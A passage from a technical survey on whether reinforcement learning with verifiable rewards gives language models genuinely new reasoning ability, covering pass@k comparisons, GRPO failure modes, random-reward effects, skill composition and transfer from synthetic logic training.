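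Pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, can rank two models differently than pass@100 does. A model that always solves the same half of the problems scores 50% at every *k*. A model that solves every problem 5% of the time scores 5% at *k* = 1 and 99.4% at *k* = 100. The second model is more useful to someone who can check answers automatically, but otherwise nearly useless.

### With enough attempts, base models win

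Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained by RL, mostly with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. Both got the same prompts and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points with 128 attempts. Tests of coding and of problems with pictures showed the same pattern, although the starting models in those tests had already had some fine-tuning.

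They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
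| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, accuracy on new problems more than doubled, while pass@256 hardly changed. Three of the five other RL algorithms tested ended that stage with a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the new ones, and pass@256 on the new ones fell by more than 4 points. With 128 problems in each step, the full run went through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times. So most of the drop in pass@256 came while the model was mainly improving on its training problems.

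The RL-trained models mostly solved problems that their starting models could also solve. On AIME 2024, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about fifty coding problems, the RL model solved one that its starting model had missed, but missed four that its starting model had solved.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper bound on what current RLVR can achieve. In contrast, the distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested. If a stronger teacher is available, SFT can supply solutions that the student would almost never have written.

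Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest how accuracy can rise so much without new methods. They sorted solutions to arithmetic and mathematics problems by approach, such as whether the model checked each step or only the final result. After RL, the models used the more successful approaches more often, while the success rate of each approach sometimes hardly changed. For example, suppose a model uses method A 30% of the time, with 80% success, and method B 70% of the time, with 20% success. Its overall accuracy is 38%. If it learns to use method A 95% of the time, its accuracy rises to 77%, even though it is no better at either method.

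But choosing a suitable method is part of reasoning. A student who knows proof by contradiction but rarely thinks to use it still has something to learn, even if they would already get full marks under pass@256.

### Why rare solutions get lost

GRPO provides no training signal when every rollout in a group fails. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight rollouts has a 0.8% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>8</sup>) of containing a success. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) gives the same kind of figure for higher success rates. The last column of the table below adds the corresponding pass@256.

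| Chance of success per attempt | A group of eight contains a success | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 23% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 92% |
| 5% | 33.7% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 57.0% | Nearly 100% |

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time counts as solved in most pass@256 tests, but more than nine out of ten training groups of eight rollouts contain no correct solution to reinforce. If the success rate is 0.1%, twenty passes through the data, or 160 rollouts, would have only a 15% chance of including a success.

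The RLVR objective doesn't require this loss. With the KL penalty of strength β described earlier and a reward of one for a correct answer, the ideal solution to the objective changes a success rate of *p* to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

This is higher than *p* whenever *p* is strictly between 0 and 1. With β = 0.2, a success rate of 0.1% would rise to about 13%. Zhou argues that the loss comes instead from training on a small number of samples. Failed groups don't reward wrong answers, but updates on other problems change the same parameters and make the model's output less varied. A rare correct solution can then become so unlikely that the model never samples it.

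Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large *k*.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model given many attempts is also more likely to get the right answer by luck. On AIME, for example, 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such luck explains why base models appear to catch up with RL-trained models.

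Wen and colleagues propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as successful only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct. If a base model reaches the right answer 2% of the time, but always through flawed reasoning, its pass@256 is 99.4% and its CoT-Pass@256 is zero. They used this measure to compare the base model Qwen2.5-32B with its RL-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, and had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judge the solutions. The RL model scored higher at every *K* up to 1,024.

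Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection, and their checks suggest that lucky guesses don't explain the base models' results. They removed AIME problems that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning, which left 18 of 30, and the results were similar. The base models also overtook the RL models in coding, where a lucky guess is very unlikely because a program has to pass a set of tests. They also read the correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 such problems, and the RL model to 23 of its 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6.

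The two studies used different models, and the human check covered only a few dozen problems, so both could be right. Their disagreement may also stem partly from how a correct chain of thought is defined. Wen and colleagues require the chain to be complete as well as accurate. A base model that skips a step can therefore fail even if its reasoning is sound, and RL models tend to write out more of their steps.

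Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning under certain conditions. Let *q* be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does (not the KL penalty here). With large groups and a standard deviation of rewards σ, the average advantages are

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-q)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{unsound}] = -\frac{q(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

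With *q* = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, sound solutions get an average advantage of +1.00 and unsound ones get an average of −0.43. Training should therefore make sound reasoning more common, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

The proof assumes that α is greater than β, but a good shortcut would violate this assumption. If counting the rules gives the right answer on the training problems more often than the model's attempts at deduction do, the signs reverse and GRPO reinforces the shortcut. The result also fits the view that RL only amplifies existing ability, because if the model never reasons soundly about a problem, *q* is zero and there is no sound solution to reinforce.

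### Counting problems gained and lost

Training could add new abilities even when pass@256 stays flat or falls, because the model may start solving some problems and stop solving others. To check for such gains, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 passes, then sampled 256 solutions to each of 976 problems from other benchmarks. The trained model solved, at least once, 38 of the 265 problems that the base model had failed on every attempt, but it no longer solved 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved.

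They attribute the losses to overtraining. Once the model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, its estimated success rate on that problem is 12.5%, which already implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't increase the number of problems the model can solve, but it still makes the model's output less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth training passes, average accuracy on the two larger benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

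Chance can also make a problem look newly solved. If a model's ability hasn't changed and two sets of 256 attempts contain one success between them, that success will fall in the later set half the time. Five successes would all fall in the later set only 3% of the time. The table below therefore separates one-off successes from repeated ones. It counts the trained model's correct solutions for problems gained and the base model's correct solutions for problems lost.

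| Correct solutions out of 256 | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

If training had changed nothing, gains and losses would be about equally common. Instead, losses outnumber gains by four to one overall, and by more than ten to one among the clearest cases. This is strong evidence that ordinary RLVR made the model lose the ability to solve some problems. The evidence that it made the model able to solve new ones is much weaker. Only three gains are individually hard to explain by chance, and among hundreds of problems a few such cases could still be luck.

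A second experiment gives better support for the idea that RL can add ability. Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. The model would learn nothing from these under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward, but here each wrong solution got a reward of −1 and no average was subtracted. Training therefore made the solutions the model had just tried less likely and left more probability for others. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

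They then developed a method that concentrates training on problems the model rarely or never solves. The trained model's pass@256 at least matched the base model's on all four benchmarks, but exceeded it by no more than 0.4 points on three. On AIME 2025, the trained model solved 19 of 30 problems and the base model solved 16. With only one training run per method, a difference of three problems isn't strong evidence of new ability. The results are better evidence that the method keeps the model from losing the ability to solve problems the base model could solve.

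*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) reports a similar count for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, comparing GRPO with Flat-GRPO. Flat-GRPO sometimes calculates the update after shifting the parameters slightly in a harmful direction, which favours parameters that still work well after small changes. The figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Solved at least once in 256 attempts | GRPO | Flat-GRPO |
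|---|---|---|
| By both the base and trained models | 57.7% | 61.2% |
| By the base model only (lost) | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| By the trained model only (gained) | 5.4% | 6.3% |
| By neither | 30.6% | 29.7% |

GRPO's gains and losses nearly cancel out, as they might if the researchers had sampled the base model twice. Three of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems, so a single problem on any of these three moves the average by two thirds of a point. Flat-GRPO's gains clearly exceed its losses, which is more encouraging. But its average pass@256 over three training runs was 67.3% ± 3.0 points, which overlaps with GRPO's 64.8% ± 3.7 points. On a coding test with a different Qwen model, Flat-GRPO lost less than GRPO but still scored below the base model, at 89.6% compared with 91.5%.

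*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) studied 13 checkpoints from the RLVR training of OLMo-2-1B. On GSM8K, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta conclude that the model already had the knowledge before RLVR. That is hard to reconcile with the rise in pass@256, which by the standard of Yue and colleagues means that the model can solve more problems. But the rise is tiny. The pass@256 test seems to have used 128 problems, so the percentages correspond to 121 and 124 problems solved.

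They also looked for changes inside the model. They planted arithmetic mistakes in solutions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the mistakes from the model's internal activity. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random flawed example above a random sound one, so guessing would give 0.5. For the main type of error, the scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 as training continued, with no clear trend. This suggests that RL didn't change how the model represents these mistakes, but a model could learn to plan better solutions without getting better at detecting arithmetic mistakes. They also first tested the model after 200 steps of RL, so they could have missed an earlier change.

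### Longer training and help from a teacher

RL may need longer training and more varied problems to produce anything new. Wen and colleagues discuss *ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged training, which suggested that earlier experiments had mostly kept to one subject and stopped before the model had explored much. In that study, longer training produced new reasoning patterns, although pass@k sometimes fell. Longer training alone doesn't seem to be enough, since pass@256 fell for both Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues when they kept training on the same few thousand mathematics problems.

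Another option is to make impossible problems solvable before RL begins. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this in three rounds with five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. In each round, they sampled up to 256 solutions per problem to find problems the model could barely solve or couldn't solve at all. They used SFT to train the model on a stronger model's solutions to ten problems of each kind, then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

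Combining RL with SFT on a teacher's solutions raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models on AIME and MATH-500, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Training that includes RL can therefore take a model well beyond what it could reach at the start. This result can't show that RL alone is enough, because the teacher's solutions gave the model examples it might never have found. Still, twenty solutions per round is very little SFT, so much of the model's improvement on other problems probably came from RL extending what those solutions taught.

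### Making new skills from old ones

Deduction largely consists of combining steps. A model that can infer B from A and C from B, but can't yet chain the two steps, would gain a new ability by learning to do so. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that in a controlled artificial setting, RL taught models to compose skills they already had separately.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found that the benefit of RL depended on the earlier SFT examples. Its problems chain together calculations in a finite number system, where each part needs the result of the one before. After SFT, the researchers ran RL on chains of three to five parts. RL greatly improved accuracy on these chains if the SFT examples had included some two-part chains, but otherwise brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately.

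The calculation about failed rollouts may explain the difference. RL has nothing to reward if a model never completes a chain, but a model that sometimes completes short chains can build on them. The models in Yuan and colleagues' experiment may have been able to combine skills occasionally before RL began.

*Composition-RL* (2026) extended the idea to ordinary mathematics by joining two existing problems so that the answer to one became a number in the other. Models trained with RL on these pairs did much better on chains of three problems than models trained on single problems.

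| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The skill carried over to longer chains than the models had practised. But these figures are average accuracies over eight attempts, so they do not show whether the models trained on single problems could have solved the same chains with more attempts. Part of the gain may come from the models getting used to the format of joined problems.

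New combinations of skills can differ in structure as well as length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the number game Countdown to separate the two. They drew each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. For example, (8 + 2) × (7 − 4) splits the work evenly between two branches, while 8 − (2 × (7 − 4)) puts nearly all of it in the right-hand one. Models trained only with RL learned to solve games with more numbers than in training and to write tree shapes they had not practised. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and continued to have trouble with trees that were heavy on the right. A general grasp of arithmetic shouldn't depend so much on the shape of the expression, so even this new ability was partly task-specific.

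The choice of training problems seems to matter more than RL's capacity to combine skills. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, models that had practised two skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that training on separate skills wasn't necessarily enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks did improve the separate skills.

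### Gains from random rewards

Some of the improvement from RLVR doesn't depend on correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

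The random rewards couldn't have taught the model which solutions were right. With random rewards, a rollout's advantage doesn't depend on its content and averages zero, so the updates should also average zero. GRPO's clipping rule can shift that average away from zero, because it limits some changes in probability more than others. Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping reinforces what the model already tends to do, and that Qwen2.5-Math has a useful tendency to reason in the style of computer code.

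Another possible explanation is that models have memorised the benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 questions when given the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises that training with random rewards makes the model more likely to retrieve answers it has stored. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested random rewards, rewards for wrong answers only, and rewards for matching a wrong answer that the model often gave. On a benchmark that the model couldn't have seen, only rewards for correct answers produced stable gains.

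Neither explanation is settled. Other researchers calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to matter, and they report gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. The starting scores are also uncertain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen2.5-Math is very sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Leaving out the usual instruction to put the answer in a box can considerably change the model's score before training, which changes the apparent gain.

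*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to test what a model already knows, applying RL to copies saved at different stages of pretraining. Early copies hardly improved, whatever rewards they received. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. Copies from a final stage, called mid-training, sometimes reached high accuracy even with random rewards. So a model may first need to acquire the relevant skills, then need feedback to use them together, and eventually need so little further change that random rewards can be enough.

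Random rewards are therefore a useful control in experiments on RLVR. If correct rewards add 29 points of accuracy and random rewards add 21, only about 8 points clearly depend on feedback about correctness. Many of the studies above used Qwen2.5-Math models, so their gains need this check. Their comparisons at large *k* also need care, because memorised answers raise the base model's pass@256.

### New abilities and general abilities

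Pass@k can help show whether an ability is new, but not whether it is general. Suppose a base model uses the contrapositive correctly in one attempt out of ten, whether the subject is pumps or contracts. If RL raises this to nine out of ten for every subject, the model has gained no new ability, but its improvement is general. Another model might learn through RL to solve Countdown games it could never solve before, and be no better at anything else. Its ability would be new but task-specific. Pandey and colleagues' claim is about generality, so the finding that RL mostly strengthens existing abilities doesn't support it.

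In Yue and colleagues' training run, accuracy after 150 steps rose by 16 points on the training problems and by 15 on new problems from the same collection. On MATH-500, which comes from another source, it rose from 34.5% to 74.4%. Some of the rise on MATH-500 may reflect answer format, but the improvement clearly extended beyond the training problems. Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, barely changed on any of the three sets, so training did not make many more problems solvable.

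Whether RL appears to add ability or reliability also depends on how long the problems are. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step deduction 12% of the time, so it will almost certainly succeed within 256 attempts. If training raises its accuracy per step to 99%, it completes the deduction 82% of the time but pass@256 stays near 100%, so the improvement looks like greater reliability. On a 100-step deduction, the first model would succeed within 256 attempts less than 1% of the time, while the second would succeed on 37% of single attempts, which looks like a new ability. Tests at large *k* on short problems can therefore underestimate what RL adds.

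The mathematical proofs of late 2026 show that language models can carry deduction beyond known solutions. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz considered the proof's central construction completely new. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Neither problem had a known solution for the models to recall. Both proofs also came in a form that the program Lean can check step by step, so they can't have reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning.

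But they don't isolate what RL contributed. The models had also learned from pretraining and other training, and people helped direct the work. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, for instance, Alpöge describes guiding the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until near the end. To measure what RL added, researchers would have to give a version of the model without RL the same problems, tools, guidance and number of attempts. RL may have taught the models new methods, or it may have made familiar methods reliable enough to sustain a very long proof.

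## Does training on logic carry over to other subjects?

A model that has learned general deduction should be able to apply it to subjects it wasn't trained on. The most direct test is to train a model on abstract logic and then test it on mathematics or science. Logic problems about invented properties suit this purpose because they contain little besides inference. Mathematics training is less suitable because it also teaches formulas and standard methods, and any of these could explain gains in other subjects.

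Skills other than deduction could still carry over. The model might learn to present its answers properly, or to write longer solutions and check them, as probably happened when SFT on the arithmetic game Countdown raised competition scores. A convincing experiment has to rule out these explanations.

### An early attempt with invented facts

Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, explain why the content of training problems matters. Suppose a model reads that the Earth orbits the Sun, that the Earth has four seasons if it orbits the Sun, and that it therefore has four seasons. This example doesn't show that the same inference works for other subjects, so the model could just as well conclude that the rule applies only to sentences about the Earth.

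Morishita and colleagues filled their arguments with random content drawn from about 100,000 words. Their corpus uses around 50 rules of inference, up to eight steps per deduction, and many ways to phrase each statement. It also includes premises that fall just short of supporting a conclusion, so that the model can learn when not to draw one. They trained the models to write out each deduction, a form of SFT they call Additional Logic Training.

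The training improved Llama-3.1-70B by up to 30 points on logic benchmarks, up to 10 on mathematics and coding, and up to 2 on tasks further from reasoning. These are the largest gains in each category, so the typical gain was smaller. Morishita and colleagues found it critical to use a method that limits forgetting, probably because the invented facts would otherwise displace real ones.

### Richer logic, larger gains

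In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used RL instead, with problems from a generator called ScaleLogic. Each problem lists facts and rules about people whose properties are random five-letter strings, and the model must choose which of four statements follows. ScaleLogic builds a proof of each statement backwards from the conclusion, then breaks three of the proofs by removing or altering one premise in each. The false options therefore look much like the true one, so the model has to search for a proof.

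They trained Qwen3-4B, a released model, with a variant of GRPO that rewarded only correct final answers. Training problems ranged from depth one to a chosen maximum, and they counted the training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy on new problems. That number grew as a power of the maximum depth, with a larger exponent for richer logics. The table converts the exponents into the extra training needed to double the depth. Its last column gives the highest average score on eight other benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science. The model averaged 49.4% on these benchmarks before this training.

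| Logic | Newly allowed rules | Training needed for twice the depth | Best average elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication only | If A, then B | 2.1 times as much | 52.0% |
| With conjunction | If A and B, then C | 3.2 times | 52.0% |
| With negation | If A, then not B | 3.4 times | 53.9% |
| With disjunction | If A, then B or C | 4.3 times | 56.2% |
| With quantification | For anyone, if A, then B | 6.1 times | 60.1% |

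Training on the richest logic raised the average by 10.7 points. Accuracy rose from 21.7% to 43.8% on AIME 2024 and from 42.6% to 48.2% on the science test GPQA-Diamond. Pass@8 rose on all six mathematics benchmarks but fell from 76.3% to 72.2% on GPQA-Diamond. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, gained 9.6 points on average.

Part of the difference between logics comes from the amount of training. The best model trained with quantification took 414 steps, while the implication-only model needed just 80, even for problems of depth 96. When Wang and colleagues compared the logics at similar depths, the implication-only model gained 0.5 points and the quantification model gained 8.1, but the first had trained for 12 steps and the second for about 280, according to their power law. Their comparison at roughly 100 steps is fairer. There, the implication-only model gained 2.3 points and the quantification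 model gained 6.3, so the kind of logic also seems to matter.

### Did the model need correct answers to improve?

Wang and colleagues repeated the training with other signals to find out whether the gains depended on solving the problems. They rewarded any answer in the required format in one run and gave rewards at random in another. They also used SFT on correct proofs written by a program. The logic included quantification, with a maximum depth of eight.

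| Training of Qwen3-4B | New ScaleLogic problems | Eight other benchmarks | ZebraLogic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% | 64.7% |
| RL, correct answers | 90.3% | 55.7% | 75.1% |
| RL, format only | 37.4% | 49.4% | 62.5% |
| RL, random rewards | 32.2% | 48.1% | 61.5% |
| SFT on proofs | 97.3% | 24.1% | 4.1% |

Neither format rewards nor random rewards helped, whereas random rewards produced much of the improvement in the Qwen2.5-Math experiments. The gain here therefore depended on feedback about correctness, and it extended to other logic puzzles with a different format and structure.

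SFT produced the best score on the training task and the worst scores elsewhere, which suggests task-specific learning but doesn't establish that SFT on logic must fail to transfer. The SFT model scored only 9.2% on GPQA-Diamond, well below chance, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Its learning rate was also ten times higher than in the RL runs, and its training text consisted of short, program-written proofs. Experiments by Ren and colleagues suggest that long solutions showing the search for an answer might have worked much better.

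The successful RL run also lengthened the model's solutions to the logic problems, from about 1,700 to 5,600 tokens, while the format-only and random runs shortened them. Wang and colleagues had started with Qwen3-4B's separate reasoning mode switched off, so logic training may partly have restored long reasoning that the model had already learned. Comparing the trained model's scores with those of the original model in reasoning mode would help show how much of its improvement was new.

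One example suggests what the longer solutions contained. The problem is to count the whole numbers *k* from −500 to 500 for which log(*kx*) = 2 log(*x* + 2) has exactly one real solution. Removing the logarithms gives the quadratic *x*² + (4 − *k*)*x* + 4 = 0. The original model solved only for values of *k* that give this quadratic a single root, got 0 and 8, and answered 2. The trained model ruled out *k* = 0, which makes the logarithm undefined, and included values of *k* for which the quadratic has two roots but only one is valid in the original equation. All 500 negative values of *k* meet this condition, so together with *k* = 8 the answer is 501. The trained model solved the problem in seven of eight attempts, while the original model failed all eight.

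For this, the trained model had to consider a case that the original model had overlooked, much as it had to examine alternatives in the logic problems, but it needed no new mathematics. Wang and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the effect, so it can't show how often considering overlooked cases accounts for the gains.

### From grid puzzles to olympiad mathematics

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, tested whether training on puzzles could help a model solve mathematics problems it couldn't solve before. They used four grid puzzles, such as Bridges, whose solutions must satisfy a set of constraints. Their starting model, OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, had been through some SFT but no RL. It could solve hardly any of the puzzles, so RL would have had almost nothing to reward. They therefore began with SFT on correct solutions from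 a stronger DeepSeek reasoning model, then applied GSPO, a variant of GRPO that treats each solution as a whole.

Another version of the RL stage added a novelty bonus for correct solutions that the SFT model was unlikely to write. The table shows pass@32 on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems.

| Stage | Pass@32 |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 16% |
| After SFT on puzzles | 23% |
| After ordinary RL on puzzles | 29% |
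| After RL with novelty bonus instead | 36% |

The total gain of 20 points is hard to explain by chance, but the differences between successive stages are only six or seven problems each. Results on other tests were weaker. On HMMT, another mathematics competition, SFT reached 46.3% and RL with the novelty bonus reached 49.6%, a difference of four problems out of 123.

Maniparambil and colleagues trained a classifier to label segments of each solution by purpose, such as calculating, checking or abandoning an approach. On the olympiad problems, the starting model wrote an average of 2.8 segments per solution. After SFT on puzzles, it wrote 19.6 and began to propose and test ideas. So the first seven points may have come from a strong teacher's way of working, which the model learned while training on puzzles, rather than from the puzzles themselves.

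RL then made the model work through an approach at greater length. The longest unbroken run of setting up, calculating and checking rose from 3.2 segments to 6.6. But the model proposed tentative ideas 70% less often and backtracked 80% less often. The novelty bonus restored much of both behaviours, and pass@32 rose further even though the unbroken runs became shorter. This fits the earlier evidence that ordinary RL can make a model lose rare but useful approaches.

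The training taught no mathematics, so the model must have used mathematics it already knew. The skill it learned was general in the sense that it applied to a subject outside the puzzles. It was also broader than deduction, because it included choosing which idea to test and deciding when to give it up, which are parts of search. A model can search well and still make invalid inferences, or search poorly and find a valid proof by luck.

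### From fictional families to real questions

Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, studied transfer between more closely related tasks. They trained models on questions about invented worlds, such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" To answer, a model has to combine facts from several fictional articles. They then tested the models on similar multi-step questions about the real world, with the necessary articles in the prompt.

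Researchers trained models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, separately on four synthetic datasets, including one about family trees and one of knights-and-knaves puzzles, where some people always lie and the rest always tell the truth. Training on each dataset improved results on all five real-world benchmarks. After training on a dataset of fictional articles, the scores of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, rose by 56% to 131% relative to its original performance. The synthetic datasets contained no facts that could have helped with these tests, so memorised facts don't explain the gains. Training directly on real questions still worked better.

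Kabra and colleagues also compared RL with SFT using arithmetic word problems with worked solutions. The next table shows the effect on HotpotQA, a set of two-step questions based on Wikipedia. F1 measures, from 0 to 1, how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Model | Before | RL for format only | SFT on arithmetic | RL on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
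| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Kabra and colleagues attribute all of the Qwen3 models' improvement to combining facts, arguing that format rewards didn't help these models. That is plausible for the smaller model, but rewarding format alone produced more than half of the larger model's gain, and the remainder is close to the margin of error. Format mattered even more for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose score rose from 0.02 to 0.43 with no reward for correct answers.

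SFT raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on new arithmetic problems from 14% to 77% without improving its HotpotQA score. RL raised arithmetic accuracy to 85% and also improved the HotpotQA score. This difference between SFT and RL is similar to the one in ScaleLogic but much smaller, and a smaller model's HotpotQA score rose a little even after SFT.

### Better at deduction, worse at everyday reasoning

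SFT studies can show whether a model that gets better at a logic task also gets better elsewhere. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, trained separate models on three symbolic tasks. The deduction task was to find truth values that satisfy a set of logical formulas, the induction task was to continue a sequence of numbers, and the abduction task was to work backwards from a goal to the facts that would make it true. The models learned from solutions by Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen3-30B.

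The researchers then tested the models on five tasks in ordinary language, including detective stories, fact-checking and FOLIO's logic problems. Another model judged whether each final answer matched the correct one, so unusual formatting affected scores less than in most studies. Before training on deduction, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 14.0% on symbolic deduction and averaged 55.4% on the ordinary-language tasks.

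| How Cao and colleagues changed the model | Llama teacher: deduction | Llama teacher: ordinary language | Qwen teacher: deduction | Qwen teacher: ordinary language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated all parameters | 24.7% | 57.5% | 67.3% | 49.9% |
| Trained small added matrices (LoRA) | 31.3% | 57.8% | 39.0% | 54.8% |
| Added and trained new layers | 37.7% | 58.7% | 70.0% | 52.0% |
| Added parallel sub-networks | 34.0% | 48.9% | 47.0% | 52.7% |

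The Qwen teacher made the student much better at symbolic deduction, but all four versions of the student did worse on ordinary-language tasks than before training. The Llama teacher solved only 33% of the deduction problems, and Cao and colleagues didn't remove its wrong solutions, yet three of the four versions trained on its solutions improved on ordinary-language tasks. We would expect the opposite pattern if better deduction caused the transfer. Cao and colleagues suggest that students learn more easily from teachers in the same model family, which would fit the evidence that training on familiar text does less damage.

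They conclude that deduction carries over best of the three kinds of reasoning, but the evidence is stronger for Qwen3-8B than for Llama. Llama's best score on FOLIO was 59.6% whether it was trained on deduction or on number sequences, so the benefit wasn't specific to deduction. When Qwen3-8B was trained on solutions from the Llama teacher, three of the four deduction-trained versions beat the original model's 78.3% on FOLIO, with a best score of 82.4%. Every version trained on induction or abduction alone scored below the original.

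Across all five ordinary-language tasks, however, 12 of the 16 Qwen3-8B versions trained with the Llama teacher did worse than the original model, and the best gained only 1.7 points. The headline gain of 14.6 points comes from a single test of explanations, WinoWhy, after Llama was trained on abduction. The same model lost 10 points on detective stories.

### Proofs that taught nothing more general

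Marchiafava, Sen and Moua report a plainer negative result in *Synthetically generated proofs in Propositional Logic and Language Model reasoning performance*. They used an automated theorem prover to produce 10,000 proofs by contradiction, turned the proofs into English, and fine-tuned two Qwen2 models on them with LoRA.

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 1.5B before | 1.5B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
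| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 78.1% | 43.3% | 22.4% |
| MMLU-Redux (many subjects) | 67.5% | 67.0% | 41.1% | 38.5% |
| CRUXEval (computer code) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | 8.4% | 7.1% | 2.8% | 1.4% |

The larger model's scores changed little, but the smaller model lost nearly half its score in school mathematics. On that test, it failed to give a usable answer about as often as before, so answer format doesn't explain the loss.

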